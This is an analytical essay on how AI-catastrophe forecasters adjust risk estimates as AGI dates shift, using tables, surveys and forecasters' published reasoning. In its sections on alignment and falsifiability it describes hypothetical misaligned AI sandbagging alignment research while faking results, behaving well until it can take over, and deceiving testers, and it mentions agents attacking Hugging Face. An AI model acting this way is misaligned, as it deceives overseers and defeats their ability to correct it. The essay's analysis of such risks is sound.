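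The choice of experts can affect an estimate of risk far more than any revision does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

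### Asking the same question in different years

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and at leading AI conferences. It asks in what year machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment rose from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in the December 2024 survey.

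The doubling of the median exaggerates how much estimates of risk rose as the date moved closer. The mean only rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a few different answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. Each survey also reached a different set of people. In the latest, about one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented.

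The dates aren't very firm either, because they depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 56 years later, in 2098. A five-year shift between surveys is therefore weak evidence of what any researcher believes.

No published panel appears to have asked the same people for both a date and a risk estimate in more than one year. A survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, comes close. It asked 421 forecasters for both before 2025 got under way, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad. AI Digest ran another survey for 2026. If it kept both questions and enough of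 the 421 came back, it could match their answers to see who changed their date, their risk estimate or both. The Forecasting Research Institute could make the same comparison by repeating its 2026 questions.

### Why a number might stay put

Kokotajlo's unchanged 70% is open to at least four explanations, and they have different consequences for how much weight the number deserves.

The forecasters' estimates of risk may never have depended on when they expected superintelligence to arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly don't rely on a date, since their argument contains no year. The same is partly true of Kokotajlo, who thinks a much longer takeoff would reduce the risk but hasn't claimed that a later start would. Asking a forecaster to estimate the risk for several arrival dates would settle the question, because the estimates should be the same if they don't depend on the date.

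Estimates of risk may also have stayed the same because the date did matter but opposing effects cancelled out. A delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also lets companies accumulate more chips. In 2026 the dates came closer just as the heads of the leading companies began calling for a slowdown. But cancellation is easy to claim afterwards, because it can explain any estimate that hasn't moved. A forecaster who believes it should be able to name the opposing changes and say roughly how large each was, preferably from notes made at the time. Exact cancellation would also be a coincidence, and it would be harder to believe if it happened again after the next revision.

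The number may also be a rough impression that the forecaster rarely recalculates. This seems the most likely explanation of Kokotajlo's 70%, because the AI Futures Project has a model for its dates but none for the risk. A researcher could check by asking him again a few weeks later, with no major news in between, or by asking for the chance that things go well instead of badly. If the risk implied by his answers varied by ten or twenty points, the unchanged headline figure would mean little.

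Finally, people may stick to a number because they have defended it in public. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would find it hard to back away from the title of their book. The head of an AI company has investors and regulators to think about, which could keep a number low as easily as high. In 2025 Kokotajlo openly moved his dates later, so he doesn't seem likely to defend a number just to be consistent, though admitting that a date has slipped is probably easier than withdrawing a warning. Comparing private answers with public ones would help test this explanation, but paying forecasters for accuracy wouldn't, because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction.

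One set of questions, asked before and after a change in dates, could distinguish all four explanations. Take an invented forecaster who gives these answers:

| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Chance of arrival, before | Chance of arrival, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 2030–2039 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Later or never | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| **Overall risk** | | **66%** | **60%** |

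The later dates alone should lower the overall risk from 66% to 60%. If the forecaster still says 66% with the second column unchanged, they haven't recalculated. If the figures in that column have gone up, something else offset the delay, and the forecaster can explain what it was. A forecaster who gives 60% in private and 66% on a podcast is defending a position. If the second column was 66% in every row from the start, the forecaster's estimate of risk never depended on the date. The AI Futures Project already publishes how likely each milestone is by a given year, so its forecasters would only have to add the second column.

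## Which premises the catastrophe conclusion rested on

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines two estimates, and a new date directly changes only one of them:

risk by year T = chance that someone builds superintelligence by T × chance of catastrophe if they do

The second factor is the conditional risk. The formula is simplified, since it assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after superintelligence.

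A hypothetical forecaster thinks superintelligence would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. After bad news for AI progress, she lowers her estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2035, but she still thinks it will almost certainly arrive this century.

| Deadline | Chance of superintelligence, before | Chance of superintelligence, after | Risk, before | Risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
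| 2035 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 2100 | 95% | 95% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The ten points that disappear from the first row have moved to the years after 2035. Someone who gives a probability of doom without a deadline is in effect estimating the figure in the second row, so a short delay should change their estimate only if it also changes the conditional risk.

### How much a delay has to help

Extra years might lower the conditional risk by giving people more time to prepare. Suppose each year of delay removes a fixed share of whatever conditional risk is left. For the same forecaster, a three-year delay would then have these effects:

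| Fall in conditional risk per year | Conditional risk after three years | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 47.5% |
| 1% | 48.5% | 46% |
| 5% | 43% | 41% |
| 10% | 36% | 35% |
| 20% | 26% | 24% |

The conditional risk has to fall by about 3.6% of its value each year to take five percentage points off the risk by 2100, and by 7.6% a year to take off ten. A forecaster who gives round numbers might not report a change smaller than five points.

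Nobody has measured how much each year of delay would lower the risk of catastrophe. Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives one of the few relevant estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He thinks the risk would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that had years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre, rushed team. If "years" meant five and time explained the whole difference, each year would lower the risk by four points, a noticeable amount. But a later date provides only the time, and the company would still have to hire the better team and give it the computing power.

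In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) modelled how long people should delay superintelligence if safety research gradually lowers the risk while people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. It is short when safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

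### A late start and a slow takeoff

The philosophers Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is probably safer than a fast one. One of their reasons is that safety researchers working today don't know what form advanced AI will take, so they have to guess which problems to study.

If they are right, an extra year before takeoff reduces risk less than an extra year during it, when researchers can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. But a company with a rival close behind may spend little of a long takeoff on safety. The next table illustrates both points with invented numbers. It assumes that each extra year before takeoff lowers the conditional risk by 2% of its value, and that each extra year companies actually use for safety during takeoff lowers it by 20%.

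| Change to the forecast | Conditional risk |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Takeoff starts three years later | 47% |
| Takeoff lasts three years longer, and companies use all of that time for safety | 26% |
| Takeoff lasts three years longer, but competition leaves only a fifth of that time for safety | 44% |

On these numbers, even a slow takeoff does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe if companies race through it. A forecaster could therefore push their predicted date for AGI three years later and reasonably keep the same estimate of doom, but would need a good reason to keep it after concluding that takeoff would be slow and companies would cooperate.

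### Arrival date and takeoff speed

The forecasters' conclusions rest mainly on four premises, which they have revised to very different degrees.

| Premise | Revised by | Left largely alone by |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives soon | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt, later in 2025 and earlier in 2026; Cotra, earlier | Hassabis since March 2025; Yudkowsky and Soares, who give no date |
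| Takeoff is fast | Lifland, whose median became two years | Aschenbrenner, at about a year in both 2024 and 2026 |
| Alignment is hard | Altman, who now thinks that even aligned AI could escape human control | Kokotajlo; Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Nobody will slow down enough | Amodei and Altman, who called for a slower pace in 2026; Alexander, who came to see a pause as realistic | Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner |

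*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay by both sides of the debate, shows how the arrival date affects the case for catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, wrote it in November 2025 with Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen. Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. They also agree that if strong AGI, which can do virtually everything top humans can, came into use within a decade, its effects wouldn't be normal at all.

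Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of the case for danger without expecting a catastrophe soon. They expect strong AGI to need a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve, and they don't think companies can build it in a laboratory. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts AI's transformative effects "over decades" and describes preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track. It would be hard to defend calling that preparation on track if the effects were due in two years.

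Without an early date, the argument no longer shows that catastrophe is near. The danger remains unless the delay is so long that superintelligence may never arrive, or the delay shows that AI develops gradually, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. A move from 2028 to 2030 meets neither condition. Larsen's median also moved from 2031 to 2033 between April and November 2025, and he still signed a statement that solving alignment was extremely important for strong AGI.

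In the essay, all five authors expected strong AGI to arrive after 2028 and the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. This common ground didn't last, and within a year the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI at the level of top experts would arrive before 2028.

The catastrophe conclusion depends more on takeoff speed than on the arrival date. In *AI 2027*, people lose control partly because they have only months to correct mistakes that would take years to fix. Aschenbrenner's pessimistic case depends on the same shortage of time. If takeoff lasted 20 years, both arguments would need another reason why people couldn't notice a failure and fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares have one, since they think a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win.

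Alexander expects a much slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped write. His median estimate is that ten years will pass between AGI and the point of no return, after which people couldn't stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and he gives a 25% chance that it takes less than three. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AI past that point will want to eliminate humanity, while Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at 70%. The two men also disagree about alignment, and their figures cover somewhat different events, so takeoff speed can't explain all of the difference. Such large disagreements between co-authors are a reason not to treat *AI 2027* as having a single estimate of the danger.

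### The difficulty of alignment

Astral Codex Ten bases the 20% on whether an AI good enough to solve alignment comes before one that can take over. Companies could run millions of copies of the alignment-solving AI to do the research, but that help would come too late if the dangerous system arrived first. Moving both milestones from 2030 to 2035 doesn't affect this argument.

Alexander sees reasons to expect either order. Companies train AI on work with clear answers and commercial value. Alignment research has fewer clear answers and less commercial value, so AI may learn to do it late. A misaligned AI might also do alignment research badly on purpose. But it would want its successor to share its goals, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while giving its developers convincing fake research, and Alexander thinks the developers could plausibly catch it.

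Alexander also finds current language models surprisingly friendly. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in general, which they call emergent misalignment. He sees this as hopeful because it suggests that a model has a broad sense of good and evil, and that pushing it towards good in some situations may improve its behaviour in others.

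In 2023 he put the chance that AI would kill humanity at about 33%. He doesn't explain why he has since lowered it to 20%, but he says his dates haven't changed since *AI 2027*, and the arguments he lists are about how models behave rather than when AGI will come. He would raise the figure to 50% if corporations did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage. So he thinks the extra work they already do lowers the risk by 30 points, which is more than the reduction from a three-year delay in any row of the earlier tables.

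If alignment turned out to be easy, the conclusion would lose its main mechanism, a superintelligence that wants something people don't. Other dangers would remain. Alexander adds a 30% chance that, if AI doesn't eliminate humanity, it permanently limits humanity's future in some other way, for example by serving a dictator. Together his figures give a 44% chance of one outcome or the other:

20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%

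Removing the first danger entirely would still leave up to 30%. The actual figure would be lower, because some of that comes from partly misaligned AI, but warnings about AI can concern dangers other than misalignment.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rely less on alignment. They think other ways of controlling AI systems will help manage the effects. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. This disagreement matters more to the risk than a two-year difference over dates, because it concerns what happens if alignment stays unsolved.

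### The ability to slow down

A permanent ban would lower the risk of catastrophe by reducing the chance that anyone builds superintelligence, and a temporary pause could lower it by making superintelligence safer when someone does build it.

Alexander considered how much the chance of a pause should lower his 20% estimate of catastrophe. He gives the United States and China a 40% chance of agreeing on a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and only 15% if America opened negotiations now. If a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should fall to 12%. He kept it at 20%, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, and partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe.

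He thinks his real figures are a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once he allows for the possibility of one, and he rounds both to 20%. If those figures are 22% and 18%, a pause would have to cut the risk nearly in half, to about 12%. He admits that he may be too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", because it sounds neither too high nor too low. This is direct evidence that a published risk estimate can stay the same while the reasoning behind it changes.

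A pause can't last indefinitely either. In its essay on *AI 2040*, Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to end it within a few decades at most. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Each side might also hide about 1.5% of its chips, which the AI Futures Project estimates would be enough for a secret intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. And chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a university could train a dangerous system.

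The longer a pause lasts, the more likely it is that another disaster happens first. For a 30-year pause, Alexander made up a 5% chance that people destroy themselves with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline, which together come to about 14%. To break even on survival, the pause would have to lower the risk from AI, which he puts at 20%, to below 7%. He thinks a 30-year pause would probably still be worthwhile, and that a five-year pause is an easy decision.

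If governments can slow AI down and choose to, the catastrophe conclusion becomes a warning about racing rather than a forecast about superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own figures already support this reading. Multiplying his 70% by his group's latest probabilities of arrival would be a mistake, because those probabilities assume that nobody slows development, while the 70% appears to allow for the possibility that somebody will.

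### Likely and urgent

Someone can think a catastrophe is likely in the coming decades without thinking that governments must act this year. The need to act now depends on how much worse things get if people wait, and therefore on whether superintelligence might arrive before they are ready.

Suppose a treaty would take four years to arrange, and the invented forecaster with a conditional risk of 50% lowers her estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives before then from 50% to 25%. The risk during those four years falls from 25% to 12.5%. If nobody signs a treaty, the risk by 2100 remains 47.5%, so she should be almost as worried as before about the century, though much less worried about the next four years.

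The later dates forecast in 2025 weakened the case for immediate action, but it was still substantial. In early 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. According to eWeek, Kokotajlo saw the later dates as a narrow window for action. A one-in-five chance of a disaster-prone technology within two years is enough reason to start preparing, but a much less convincing reason for emergency measures that would be very costly if the technology took another ten years to arrive.

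By November 2026 the problem had become that inspection might come too late. Alexander had estimated in July that the technology for mutual inspection of data centres would take a year or two to get ready, which means mid-2027 at the earliest. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the inspectors may not have their equipment in time. That makes the problem more urgent even for people who are no more pessimistic about alignment than before.

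Even a high probability of disaster doesn't settle what to do. Bostrom points out that everyone alive will die anyway without radically better medicine, which superintelligence might provide. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Kokotajlo also uses, and prefers to think of risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence works out. Building it immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%:

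(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This result depends on counting only the lives of people who already exist. If future generations matter too, extinction is far worse than 8 billion early deaths, and a long delay can be justified. Bostrom leaves the question of future generations for later work. When he allows for safety research, the best course in many of his cases is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Anthropic's 14-day promise, considers the paper an argument for speeding up and, in *full speed ahead*, calls that position abhorrent. Their dispute is largely about values and could continue even if they agreed on every date and probability.

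### Whether the warning can fail

Kokotajlo pushed his dates back in 2025 but kept his conclusion. One objection is that if his AGI forecast can move from 2027 to 2030 and back to 2027 while his probability of doom stays at 70%, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his warning.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who offered to bet against Musk, came close to this objection after Kokotajlo moved his date. He repeated his earlier description of the scenario as "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He had argued that the future it described was conceivable but that events were vastly more likely to go differently. He was angriest that, in his view, America had built its policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was also annoyed.

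The future will almost certainly differ from the story, but that is a weak criticism because it is true of any detailed scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to get the main developments right and knew that most details were unlikely. They gave the specific goals of the story's AI, for example, perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The warning would still hold if the AI wanted something else that was equally bad for people.

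A more serious problem is that near-term events may not show whether Kapoor and Narayanan or the *AI 2027* team is right. The two sides collaborated, and at a workshop in July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and another researcher spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Both sides thought AI might soon match experts on nearly every existing benchmark and might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029, so neither result would show who was right. The five collaborators called for measurements that could distinguish between their two predicted futures, and some of them began working on these.

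Forecasters can also argue about which measurement matters. When the AI Futures Project graded progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up research on AI software. An average over many predictions can look good even when the most important one is far off. A forecaster who chooses the most important measurement in advance will find it harder to explain away a miss.

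The best reply to the objection is that when superintelligence will arrive and whether it will be dangerous are separate questions with separate evidence. If it arrives later than forecast, the forecaster misjudged the pace of AI progress, but the delay doesn't show whether the warning of danger was wrong. Evidence about the danger includes whether models pursue goals nobody gave them, whether tests catch this, and what companies do afterwards. OpenAI's agents provided some of that evidence when they attacked Hugging Face, and it would be just as relevant if superintelligence were 30 years away.

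This reply works very well for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument contains neither a date nor a takeoff speed. It works only partly for Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, who think the danger comes largely from a fast takeoff. If Lifland is right that a late date makes a slow takeoff more likely, a missed date is also a reason to think the danger is smaller. They can keep their estimates of the danger, but would need to explain why the takeoff will be fast anyway.

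Marcus's argument about urgency is stronger. A date of 2027 does more to persuade politicians to act immediately than "sometime this century" does, so people who used the date to press for action should correct it just as prominently. Lifland acknowledged that the name *AI 2027* helped focus readers on the year more than the authors had expected. But by the same reasoning, if a later date weakened the case for urgent action in 2025, the earlier dates of November 2026 strengthened it.

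The sceptics have also made claims that events could prove wrong. Marcus wrote flatly that AGI wasn't coming in 2027 or in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate of AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress is evidence of movement towards that, though people still direct the work there. Alexander, for his part, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that if AI produces only a few clever innovations in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything".

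### Missed dates and trust

Some of these forecasters have missed dates, but fewer than the headlines suggest. Musk's forecasts for 2025 failed, as did Amodei's for how much code AI would write. Kokotajlo and Lifland had revised their forecasts, but none of their published median dates for AGI had passed by the start of December 2026, so neither had missed one.

One miss shouldn't change anyone's opinion much. Suppose a reader gives even odds that a forecaster is well calibrated or too alarmist. A well-calibrated forecaster's medians come too early half the time, and an alarmist's, say, 80% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the forecaster is well calibrated falls from 50% to 38%. After three independent misses, it falls to 20%. Three forecasts of the same event for the same year, like Musk's for 2025, count as little more than one.

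Readers can judge a forecaster's revisions before the predicted date arrives. A good forecaster's probability for a fixed year should rise and fall with the news, not drift predictably in one direction. If readers can tell that the next revision will be downwards, the forecaster should already have made it. Greenblatt's revisions look healthy by this standard, since his probability for the start of 2029 fell in 2025 and recovered in 2026. Musk's look worse because he has kept moving his deadline later.

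Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, praises *AI 2027* as remarkably accurate so far and notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. These are good reasons to listen to both teams about what AI will be able to do next year. They are weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people, because nobody has ever been able to check a forecast of that and learn from the result. For the same reason, a missed date shouldn't do much to discredit a forecaster's judgement of the danger.

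Trust should fall further when the forecasters' mistakes reveal a habit that could affect their judgement of both timing and danger. The largest errors that critics and the authors found in the original *AI 2027* simulation had made its dates too early. People who overlook reasons for slower progress may also overlook reasons for safety, so it seems fair to trust their risk estimates somewhat less. The reduction should be modest, because the authors published the corrections and progress in 2026 then turned out faster than their corrected forecasts. Their predictions about alignment itself, such as how often the next generation of models will deceive its testers, would be better evidence of how well they judge danger.
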